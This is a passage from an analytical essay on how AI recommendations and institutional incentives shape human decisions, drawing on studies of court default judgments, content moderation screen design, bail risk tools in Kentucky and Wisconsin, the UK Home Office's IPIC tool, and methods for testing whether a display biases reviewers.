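The best evidence on disputes about facts comes from a system designed for a court in California. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must first verify roughly a dozen legal requirements, often in a few minutes. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) examined 100 cases in which the court had granted default judgments. Four had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment, and 37 needed corrections before judgment was granted.

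Their assistant handles seven requirements separately. For each one, a language model picks quotations from the case file, and the software confirms that they appear there. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the quotations. The software confirms only that the quotations exist, so the reviewer still has to decide whether they meet the requirement.

In a test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 25.9% less time. They gained most on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages. On the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%.

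On another requirement, that the company must not request more than it originally claimed, accuracy was 90% with or without the assistant. But the published rates imply that students with the assistant caught about 18 of 19 defects, compared with about 11 for students without it, and wrongly rejected about 20 sound cases, compared with about 14. On two other requirements, students with the assistant caught fewer defects than those without it, by two at most.

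Averaged over the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right about 93% of the time, and students without it were right 88% of the time. The assistant alone did about as well as the students who used it. Much of the gain could therefore have come from students following its good recommendations, which they could see throughout. The experiment doesn't show that splitting the law into separate requirements helped, because students without the assistant worked from the same list of requirements.

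The same court has a dispute about what the hearsay rules mean. Several judges are considering a stricter reading, and no quotation from a debtor's file could settle whether they should adopt it. On a platform, reviewers who each decided for themselves what "displays" means would treat identical posts differently. The policy team should settle that question once, and the screen should then show the team's reading. Until the team does so, the reviewer needs a way to refer the post.

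A learned judgment may be useful here. If experienced reviewers have consistently left up posts by witnesses, their decisions are some evidence of how the platform has understood its rule. But the classifier learned only from those decisions, which don't show whether a reviewer thought hard about the word "displays" or clicked through too quickly.

### Whether the reviewer may depart from the rule

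The third kind of conflict arises only if someone has the authority to set the rule aside. In the California court nobody does, because the law forbids a default judgment if any requirement is unmet. A platform might allow its reviewers to make exceptions, reserve them for supervisors or not allow them at all. The screen has to state truthfully which of these holds:

- "You may leave this post up even if the rule covers it. If you do, give a reason."
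- "You must apply the rule. If you think it should not apply here, send the post to the policy team."

A reviewer who is allowed to depart from the rule may never learn this if she sees only a button to confirm the removal. If she isn't allowed to, asking her whether to make an exception invites a decision that a supervisor will reverse. Her beliefs about her authority also affect how to interpret her decisions. If she thinks she has to apply the rule, she will remove the post however good the case for leaving it up, and an observer could wrongly attribute the removal to the influence of the citation.

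Identifying the right rule also doesn't lead people to a proportionate response. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, participants chose which provision each post broke and what the platform should do about it. When the AI favoured an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments on several provisions chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single provision highlighted. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the better display, with several provisions, led to milder action.

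### Calculating an answer from both sides

Computer scientists have developed methods for handling such conflicts in a field called formal argumentation. A program represents claims and evidence as a network in which some items support or attack others, then calculates which claims can be accepted.

*Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (Čyras and Oliveira, 2019) applied one such method to patients with several illnesses, whose treatment guidelines can contradict each other. In its example, one guideline recommends a group of painkillers that includes aspirin, because they reduce blood clotting. Another advises against aspirin because it can cause stomach bleeding. Each recommendation has a strength on a scale from −1 ("must not") through −0.5 ("should not"), 0 ("may") and 0.5 ("should") to 1 ("must").

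For a patient with stomach bleeding, there are now arguments both for and against aspirin. A doctor could avoid the conflict by giving ibuprofen, which belongs to the same group of drugs. If only aspirin is available, the choice may depend on the patient's wishes or, if the patient has no preference, on which treatment goals the doctor considers most important.

Two features of this method would be useful on a moderation screen. Stating the rule's strength would show the reviewer whether it is a "must" or a "should". Searching for an alternative could reveal a way to resolve the conflict. If the policy allows it, the reviewer could put the witness's image behind a click-through warning, which would protect people from seeing it unexpectedly and preserve the record of the attack. She is unlikely to think of this if the only buttons are "Remove" and "Leave up".

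Another reason the method fits the witness's case less well is that the classifier's 84% has no stated purpose. Both sides of the aspirin conflict are written recommendations with stated effects, so a program can compare them with the patient's goals. With the 84%, someone would first have to guess why earlier reviewers left such posts up and turn that guess into an argument.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible structure. It gives an initial weight between 0 and 1 to every possible answer, every piece of evidence, and every link by which one item supports or opposes another. The program combines these weights into a strength for each answer and ranks the answers. In a simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31.

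They also list principles for a fair ranking. Equivalence requires two answers with the same initial weight and the same evidence for and against them to rank equally. Balance requires the ranking to stay the same when the evidence changes, as long as support and opposition remain equally strong. Both would rule out a calculation that favoured an answer merely because it came first or had a rule number attached.

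But these principles apply only after someone has set the weights. If the platform gives the cited rule a weight of 1 and the learned judgment a weight of 0.84, it has already decided that the rule counts for more. It may have good reasons, but they don't come from the formula. The advantage of the structure is that reviewers can see the weights, dispute one, and check what changes.

The ranking is also effectively a verdict, so it could influence a reviewer who saw it first as any other verdict would. The proposal is a position paper with no user test, so it is unknown whether people would examine the weights or just read off the top answer.

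### Two screens for the witness's post

A limited search found no experiment that set a cited rule against a learned judgment and measured what people decided. Vicente and Matute came close by showing students AI labels that contradicted a written criterion for diagnosing a disease. But the criterion gave the right answer for every image, so there was no real question about whether to apply it.

Another study, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, varied whether an AI recommended a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy and whether a doctor accepted the advice. The nonstandard dose resembles a learned judgment that departs from a rule. But participants only read about the doctor's decision and judged it.

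The two screens below are therefore proposals based on evidence from related tasks. The first resembles an ordinary alert:

- Violation: remove
- Graphic violence rule: "Remove any post that displays severe injuries from real violence."
- The image, with the injuries outlined
- In small type: "Classifier score for leaving up: 84%"
- Two buttons, "Confirm" and "Override"

The second takes the reviewer through the case in this order:

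1. She sees the full image, the caption, the account and a news report of the attack. Each piece of evidence has a label for the condition it bears on, such as "real violence" or "severe injuries".
2. She sees the whole rule, its purpose and its three conditions: the violence is real, the injuries are severe, and the post displays them. The purpose is to protect people from seeing such injuries without warning and to deny attackers an audience. A line below states whether she may depart from the rule.
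3. The screen marks the disputed condition with a question: "Does a post that documents an attack 'display' the injuries?"
4. She sees two similar posts that earlier reviewers removed and two that they left up, with their reasons if they gave any.
5. She sees the likely harm from each mistake. A wrongful removal silences a witness and may destroy evidence, while wrongly leaving the post up exposes people to the injuries and may distress the victim's family.
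6. She records a finding on each condition and then a provisional decision. No answer is selected in advance.
7. Only now does she see the two conclusions. The rule-matching model found all three conditions met, which means "remove". The classifier answered "leave up" with a score of 84%, and a note explains that this predicts what earlier reviewers would have done.

She can then change her decision, and the system saves both versions.

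The labels in the first step have some experimental support, though only from language models. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check another AI's restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. When the reviews did not show which restaurant they concerned, the models rejected many correct recommendations. In about 60% of those cases, the explanation given was that the evidence could not be connected to the restaurant. Labeling the reviews eliminated that explanation and sharply reduced the wrongful rejections. People may not have the same difficulty, but labels take little effort to add.

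The same experiment is a reason to leave out any account of how thoroughly the system checked the post. Each step towards a more detailed account of the AI's checking raised the odds of a wrongful rejection by about 44%. One model's rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two most advanced models hardly changed. With people, the worry is usually the opposite, that such an account would make them too trusting, but in either case it adds no information about the post itself.

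The Snapchat study supports splitting the rule into conditions, because moderators made little use of a policy paragraph but worked faster when labels connected the policy to particular words. The study measured speed on posts that mostly did break the rule, so it is an inference that separate conditions also help a reviewer notice when one is unmet.

Reviewers can examine past cases to assess a learned judgment, as they can examine the text of a cited rule. Choosing the cases is difficult. Suppose earlier reviewers left up 42 of the 50 most similar posts and removed eight. Showing two examples of each would make their decisions look evenly divided, but showing the count would reveal the classifier's conclusion. The second screen shows the examples first and could add the count in the last step. The examples should also date from after the last rule change, because older decisions may have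 followed different instructions.

The harm from each mistake belongs on the screen because it determines how sure a reviewer should be before she removes a post. She should remove it when the probability that it ought to go is greater than

cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of wrongly leaving it up)

If wrongly removing a post is as bad as wrongly leaving it up, the probability that it breaks the rules has to exceed 50% to justify removal. If wrongful removal is three times as bad, the probability has to exceed 75%. A reviewer who is 65% sure would remove the post in the first case and leave it up in the second. If the platform doesn't state how bad each mistake is, she has to guess, and a word such as "violation" may affect her guess. But a vivid description of one harm could tilt her decision too, so the descriptions of the two harms should be similar in length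 and detail. No experiment described here has tested this element.

Asking the reviewer for her findings before showing her the AI's conclusions has better support. The earlier studies of deciding first suggest that this would make her decision more independent rather than more accurate. Recording a separate finding for each condition would also help the platform afterwards. If she records that all three conditions are met but leaves the post up, the platform knows that she set the rule aside. If she records that the post doesn't "display" the injuries, the dispute is about what that word means, and the policy team can rewrite the rule.

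The second screen still presents the two sides unequally. It quotes a rule that begins with "Remove", so the reviewer can easily guess the rule-matching model's output. She can also infer from the question about the disputed condition that something is in doubt. Leaving out the rule would avoid both hints, but then she couldn't apply it.

### Whether hiding the conclusions withholds useful information

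One objection to the second screen is that the reviewer would decide better if she had the two conclusions from the start, because the classifier may have learned from thousands of similar posts, more than any reviewer could remember.

The screen still shows the conclusions, but later, so they keep part of their value. If reviewers switched as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, showing a conclusion after they make their own decision would do more good than harm as long as the model was right in more than about 37% of disagreements.

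In the earlier example of an ordinary queue, showing the AI's answer afterwards would correct about eight wrong decisions per hundred posts and change about three right ones to wrong. In the queue of hard posts, it would correct about six and change nearly as many to wrong.

Even when a late conclusion does no net harm, it takes up the reviewer's time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, point out that experts must spend effort reconciling their own view with advice that contradicts it, and may start to ignore an AI that requires this too often. Their system gives advice only when the expected benefit, given how likely the person is to accept the advice, outweighs that effort. They tested it only with simulated people. By their reasoning, a platform could skip the last step for kinds of post on which the classifier has a poor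 record.

Showing a conclusion early would still be better if the AI were right often enough. In the experiment on German law, showing arguments on several provisions did 28 percentage points better than highlighting an answer when the AI was wrong, and 4.7 points worse when it was right. These results suggest that the two displays would do equally well if the AI were right about 86% of the time. The 4.7-point loss is uncertain, so the true break-even rate could be quite different.

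Many systems may be right that often on ordinary posts, but when the rule-matching model and the classifier contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example of two models, the better one was right in only 57% of their disagreements. An early conclusion is therefore unlikely to be reliable enough when a rule and a learned judgment conflict.

The second screen would also be slower. When the AI was right, participants in the German law experiment took a median of 236 seconds with arguments on several provisions and 204 seconds with one provision highlighted. A moderator who normally spends 18 seconds on a post, as those at Snapchat did, could not work through seven steps each time. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving such displays for uncertain or risky cases. If a platform used the second screen only for the 5% of posts on which its two models disagreed, and each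 of those posts took two minutes longer, the average time per post would rise by six seconds, or about a third.

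## Courts and public offices, where rejecting a recommendation has a cost

Suppose the system recommends removing the witness's image, but the reviewer thinks it should probably stay up. If she wrongly removes it, she has made the same mistake as the system. If she wrongly leaves it up, her manager can see that she rejected a correct recommendation. She may remove the image to avoid the second mistake, even though she is not convinced that it should come down.

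The best evidence on how blame affects reviewers comes from courts and public offices, where judges and immigration officials have to answer for their decisions. Most of the experiments described so far could not detect this effect, because nobody blames an online worker for misjudging a film review.

### How blame changes a decision

Suppose an ordinary error costs the reviewer 1, and an error made against the recommendation costs her 1 + Δ, where Δ is the extra blame. By the same calculation as for the two kinds of mistake in the previous section, rejecting the recommendation is the cheaper choice for her when w, the chance that it is wrong, is high enough:

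w > (1 + Δ) / (2 + Δ)

If a reviewer faces no extra blame for wrongly rejecting a recommendation, she rejects it when it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrongful rejection is penalized twice as heavily as any other error (Δ = 1), she has to be 67% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose she is 60% sure that it is wrong on each of 100 posts, and it is in fact wrong on 60 of them. She follows it every time and makes 60 errors, when rejecting it every time would have led to 40.

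A manager can create this extra blame without meaning to. Suppose a platform audits half of the recommendations that reviewers reject and a tenth of those they accept, and treats every error it finds alike. A wrong rejection is then five times as likely to be found as a wrong acceptance, so Δ is 4, and the reviewer has to be 83% sure that a recommendation is wrong before she rejects it.

In the data, the effect of extra blame for rejecting a recommendation can look just like anchoring. With Δ = 1, a reviewer who thinks a post is equally likely to deserve removal or to deserve staying up will follow whichever recommendation the system gives. Hiding the recommendation until she has formed her own view protects her from anchoring, but the extra blame still applies when she makes her final decision.

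The formula is a special case of a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In the general model, the two kinds of error can have different losses and different penalties. McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible reasons for a penalty. One is institutional, such as an audit or a public backlash, and the other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people treat the recommended option as their starting point, a loss from departing from it feels worse. A fairer audit would address the institutional penalty but not necessarily the loss aversion.

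An example from their paper shows how much the penalty can cost. Each case has two clues, both numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer sees one clue and the system sees the other. Applied to moderation, a post ought to go if the clues add up to 1 or more, and the system recommends removal if its own clue is above 0.5. The reviewer would be right 75% of the time alone. If both kinds of error cost the same, and the penalty applies whichever answer the system recommends, the model gives these results:

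| Extra blame (Δ) | How sure she must be to reject | Recommendations rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 86.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 83.0% |
| 8 | 90% | 5% | 79.5% |
| Extremely large | Nearly 100% | Almost none | 75% |

A moderate penalty for rejecting a recommendation does little harm here, because the recommendations it stops the reviewer from rejecting are mostly close calls. An extremely large penalty removes the whole benefit of having two sources of information, so she does no better than she would alone. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

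They suggest that the system give recommendations less often if people are afraid to reject them, or answer "don't know" when its confidence is low. A reviewer who sees "don't know" has no recommendation to contradict and learns that the case is hard. This adds to the accuracy-based arguments for withholding the verdict on hard posts.

The model assumes that the reviewer knows how likely she is to be right. If she is overconfident, a penalty could improve her decisions. Suppose she feels 65% sure that certain recommendations are wrong, but only 40% of them are. With Δ = 1 she follows them, which is the better choice. This possibility matters in court. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Making it easier to reject recommendations might not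 have helped those judges.

### What happened when Kentucky began to recommend leniency

To show that a recommendation changes incentives, a researcher has to separate it from the information that comes with it. A change in Kentucky's bail system made this possible. When police arrest someone there, a court officer describes the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge decides within minutes whether the person must post money to leave jail. From March 2011, court officers used a fixed checklist to predict whether the person would miss court or be rearrested. The checklist produced a score from 0 to 24, and officers could tell the judge whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk.

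In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money from people at low or moderate risk, meaning those with fewer than 14 points. The checklist stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasons that if the recommendation worked only by informing judges, it should have changed nothing, because they already had access to the risk level. But if it reduced the blame for releasing someone who then committed a crime, judges should have become more lenient.

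Judges became more lenient. Albright analysed about 131,000 cases and used the high-risk group, which received no recommendation, as a comparison. Among low- and moderate-risk cases, the share with no money requirement rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

Some of that rise could come from information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% near the 14-point cut-off. About 16% of cases there had received lenient bail, so the increase amounts to five or six more lenient decisions per hundred cases.

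Another check was limited to people with only minor charges and no risk factors. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too, even though a judge could easily tell without a checklist that they were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame on judges who follow it, rather than adding blame for those who don't. The two have the same effect in the simple model. If a judge bears half the usual blame for an error she makes by following the state's recommendation (0.5) and the full blame for an error she makes by departing from it (1), she departs only when she is 67% sure the recommendation is wrong. Her threshold would be the same if the blame for wrongly departing had doubled instead.

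The evidence that the recommendation affected judges' decisions is stronger than the evidence that blame was the reason. The recommendation came from the state legislature, so judges may have followed it out of duty, believing it reflected what the law now required. They also had to give a reason to depart from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's results are consistent with the blame explanation, as the paper says, but they don't rule out these others.

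Elections provide a more direct test because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not the information the algorithm uses. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little. This fits the blame model, since releasing a defendant against a recommendation would be especially damaging during a campaign. But judges would also detain more people if they simply wanted to look tough before an election.

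Blame also depends on which errors become visible. Albright points out that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but nobody finds out when she detains someone who would have behaved well. On a platform, a graphic post wrongly left up may bring complaints from thousands of users, while a wrongful removal may be visible only to the witness. If so, a reviewer would find it harder to reject a recommendation to remove the post than one to leave it up, even if she considered both mistakes equally bad.

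The recommendation in Kentucky had a clear effect, but judges often did not follow it. Even after an increase of 15 points from 31%, they still required money in more than half of the cases where the state recommended against it. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms based on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools.

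These findings are compatible with Albright's. A defendant who has to post money bail may pay it and go home, so reducing the use of money bail doesn't reduce the number of people in jail by the same amount. Albright also studied only the first bail decision in each case, and only until June 2013.

### When an official has to explain a rejection

A system can also require more work from reviewers who reject its recommendations. Britain's Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called IPIC, short for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. It applies a set of "business rules" to immigration records, recommends what a caseworker should consider doing next and ranks the cases by priority.

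The campaign group Privacy International obtained IPIC's training materials through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that these features push officials towards accepting recommendations, especially when they have targets and a backlog of cases.

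The effort of writing an explanation works differently from blame, because the official has to make it even when she is right to reject. Let k be that effort, measured against the cost to her of an ordinary error. Without any extra blame, she rejects when

w > (1 + k) / 2

If an error causes her as much trouble as 20 minutes of work, and an explanation takes four minutes, k is 0.2 and she has to be 60% sure the recommendation is wrong before she rejects it. If mistakes rarely come to light, so that an error causes her only four minutes of trouble on average, k is 1 and she gains nothing by rejecting a recommendation, even if she is certain it is wrong. Having to fill in even a short form can therefore strongly influence officials who never hear what happened to the people in their cases.

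The Home Office disputes this description of the tool. Its account is set out in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain. The Home Office says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and can accept or reject it. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. By its account, accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, which staff still have to enter in a separate system.

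If this account is accurate, the lack of targets removes one possible source of blame, and accepting a recommendation also takes some work because the systems are separate. But reviewers still have to make the effort to explain a rejection. This requirement may be useful, since the explanations could help the Home Office find faulty rules. To find recommendations that were wrongly accepted, the Home Office would also have to check some of the accepted ones.

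The Home Office says that IPIC only helps caseworkers decide which case to work on next and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, but Privacy International says that the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description and agreed that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. However, it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not whether IPIC complied with data protection law.

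Privacy International raised that second question in a formal complaint to the ICO in August 2025. In *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, it claims, among other things, that human review is so inadequate that some decisions may in effect be fully automated. The complaint also covers a tool that recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Privacy International says in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, which is typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device the person carries. Officials used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

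Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that the ICO was investigating, but Privacy International's page on the complaint still listed no outcome in May 2026. The ICO has since reprimanded the Home Office over another system, a border watchlist called Helios. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff had no effective way to report wrong information about travellers. After the Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system, staff raised more than 6,500 incidents, and about 5,000 incorrect records came off the watchlist. The reprimand shows that officials may leave errors in place because reporting them is too difficult, even if nobody has told them to trust the system, though it doesn't show that IPIC is unlawful.

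Neither the training materials nor a high acceptance rate can show how much IPIC's design influences caseworkers. The Home Office could find out by requiring caseworkers in a random half of cases to give an explanation whether they accept or reject a recommendation, then comparing the rejection rates in the two halves.

### What risk scores have changed in court

Judges often depart from risk scores, which suggests that blame and effort do not have large effects everywhere. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole, most of it from the United States. They concluded that the tools have so far had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions, and found no sign that judges rely on them too much.

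The strongest evidence in the review is a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessment adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, such as previous failures to appear in court.

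Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But across 1,891 cases, the rates of wrongly releasing or wrongly restricting defendants did not differ significantly between cases with and without the assessment. As with the clinicians in the first section, the agreement rate doesn't measure the assessment's influence.

The trial's results make a large effect on errors unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one. If each group had about half of the cases and 30% of defendants had the measured outcome, chance could produce a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. How researchers assign cases to judges can also affect such an estimate.

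The assessment could also have influenced judges without changing their error rate, if it led them to correct some mistakes and make an equal number of new ones. It may also have been of little use to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that the assessment's recommendations were unnecessarily harsh and were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions. Judges who followed it more closely might therefore have made worse decisions.

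Earlier studies without random assignment found larger changes. The review cites an analysis of 22 of them by Viljoen and colleagues, in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, but its size depends on the initial incarceration rate. If 40% of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, the rate would fall substantially, to about 30%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk tool often change other policies at the same time, as Kentucky did.

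A tool's influence may also fade. Stevenson and Doleac found that the risk scores Virginia judges received for sentencing influenced their decisions less over time. If judges had gradually stopped thinking for themselves, we would expect the scores' influence to grow.

Judges who often reject recommendations may not have good reasons for doing so. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were more likely to exceed the tool's recommended sentence when the defendant was Black, even after accounting for other factors. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's risk tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release, and that judges followed its recommendations inconsistently across types of defendant.

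A few judges use their discretion well. In the later version of the study by Angelova and colleagues, which covered 62 judges, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information beyond the algorithm's score, but only the better-performing judges used what was relevant. Blaming judges more for every rejection would discourage both groups from overriding the algorithm.

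### Why courts and laboratories can give different results

The experiments in earlier sections often found that wrong AI recommendations led people to make wrong decisions, whereas judges frequently ignore recommendations. One reason is that judges have much more information. They may see police reports, hear from lawyers and watch the defendant answer questions. Participants in most risk-score experiments see only a short list of facts that the algorithm also uses, so they have little reason to disagree with its score.

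Judges also receive recommendations from people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who follows the prosecutor can share the blame for a bad decision, so a risk score that conflicts with the prosecutor's recommendation may have little effect.

The tools differ too. Most risk scores in American courts are simple sums of points and are only fairly accurate. Researchers often measure their accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would give 50%, and a review of six pretrial tools found values between 64% and 73%. A judge may reasonably give such a score little weight. We therefore can't infer from the court results how judges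 would respond to a more accurate language model that gives fluent written reasons for its recommendation.

The contrast between laboratories and courts is smaller when laboratory participants use the same kind of tool as courts do. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. Some of the apparent difference between the two settings may therefore be due to how strong the advice was.

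Experimenters can choose cases with known answers and count how often people accept a wrong recommendation. Court data miss some errors because nobody can observe whether a person in jail would have offended if the judge had released her. Judges may also base a sentence on factors other than the risk of reoffending, such as the seriousness of the crime, so a judge who departs from the risk score may be pursuing a different goal rather than making a different prediction.

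The law students who tested the California court assistant described in the previous section had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff typically spend about four, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). The students received a $100 gift card and dinner for taking part, and no debtor suffered if they missed a defect. Court staff have less time to question a recommendation and more to lose if they reject a correct one, so they might follow the assistant more often than the students did. But they also have years of experience with such cases, which could lead them to follow it less often.

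Judges are also unusually independent, and other officials may defer to recommendations more easily. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, describes a police inspectorate report which found that some officers treated facial recognition scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries. The group's summary doesn't give the number of officers who did this. An officer trying to identify a stranger in a photograph may have nothing to compare the score with, whereas a judge has a case file. A content moderator is probably somewhere in between. She can see the whole post, but she has only seconds to decide, and her employer can track every recommendation she rejects.

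### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in courts and immigration. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the system's output. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as courts and immigration, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

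Awareness of automation bias may help an official who trusts a system too much, but it does little for one who already believes a recommendation is wrong and follows it because rejecting it would take more work or bring more blame. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that officials be able to reject a recommendation, but not that rejecting it be as easy as accepting it.

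## Testing whether a display favours one side

A platform can count overreliance only if it knows the right answer. Someone may eventually find out whether the injuries in the witness's image are real, but there may be no fact that settles whether the rule should yield to a witness, in which case nobody can score the reviewer's decision as right or wrong. The reliance level that Guo and colleagues define avoids only part of this problem. A platform can count how often a reviewer sides with the AI when they differ without knowing the right answers, but it needs those answers to judge whether that is too often.

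A platform can still test whether its screen is neutral, meaning that screen features irrelevant to the case don't change reviewers' decisions. The methods are standard, but none of the experiments described so far has applied them to a screen where a rule and a learned judgment conflict.

### Swapping what should make no difference

Suppose the screen has one panel for the rule and another for the classifier's assessment. For each decision, the platform chooses at random which panel comes first. Then:

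presentation effect = share upholding the rule when it comes first − share upholding it when the classifier comes first

If reviewers uphold the rule in 70% of decisions under the first layout and 60% under the second, the presentation effect is 10 percentage points. Because the posts, the rule and the scores are the same, the layout changes the outcome in at least one decision in ten, regardless of which outcome is right.

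The true share could be higher because opposite shifts cancel out. Putting the rule first might make new moderators follow it more but irritate experienced ones into following it less, so the average shift would be close to zero. The platform should also compare the layouts separately for new and experienced moderators, and for different kinds of post.

The same experiment can also test colour and labels. If the platform randomises order, colour and labels independently, there are eight layouts, and every decision counts towards all three comparisons. Reviewers need to know which panel contains the rule, so the platform can't swap the words "rule" and "classifier". It can swap the labels "A" and "B", or compare a button marked "Override" with one marked "Leave up".

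### A comparison group and a panel

To find out which layout causes a presentation effect, the platform needs a third group that sees only the case and the text of the rule. If this group upholds the rule 61% of the time, the rule-first layout is probably the one that changed reviewers' decisions. If it upholds the rule 80% of the time, both layouts made reviewers less likely to uphold it, perhaps because the classifier's assessment persuaded them.

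That persuasion could be reasonable, since the assessment contains information that the third group lacked. An independent panel helps judge whether it was. Before the test begins, its members study each post at length and answer separately, without seeing any AI conclusions. If the panel upholds the rule in about 65% of cases, the assessment brought reviewers closer to what people decide after careful study.

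The panel's answers are still opinions, and a small panel gives only a rough estimate. If five people each judge 20 posts, chance could move the panel's share by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction, even if all 100 judgments were independent.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used both a comparison without AI and an expert panel. They gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before recruiting the physicians, they had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment. Each physician saw one kind of AI advice and handled one randomly chosen case without any.

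| What physicians saw | Chose a treatment the panel rated optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. To tell whether the recommendation helped or the warnings did harm, each must be compared with cases decided without advice. That comparison didn't settle the question, because none of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice.

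The most direct advice produced the best decisions even though it was usually poor, which also complicates the case for withholding a verdict. Physicians often responded to a poor recommendation by choosing a similar but better treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case, though only seven participants commented on doing anything like this. The panel's ratings are also less reliable than a known answer, because unaided physicians chose an average of nearly eight different treatments per case.

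Counting how often people agree with the AI would miss this kind of influence. A reviewer who sees "remove" set against "leave up" on a moderation screen might instead put the image behind a warning, so the platform should record that choice separately.

### Planted cases

The platform can measure errors directly by mixing in posts with agreed answers, such as those the whole panel judged the same way. It needs both posts that plainly break the rule and posts that plainly don't, because a layout could reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

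Suppose that, with the rule first, reviewers wrongly remove 18% of the planted posts that should stay and wrongly leave up 8% of those that should go. With the classifier first, they wrongly remove 10% and wrongly leave up 15%. Sensitivity (d') is 2.32 under both layouts, so reviewers distinguish the two kinds of post equally well. The decision threshold (c) is −0.25 with the rule first and 0.12 with the classifier first, so reviewers require less evidence for removal when they see the rule first.

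Posts with agreed answers are usually easier than real disputes, and the layout may matter less when a reviewer has little doubt. So a small effect on planted posts doesn't show that the screen is neutral on the witness's post.

### How many decisions the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the platform needs this many decisions per layout:

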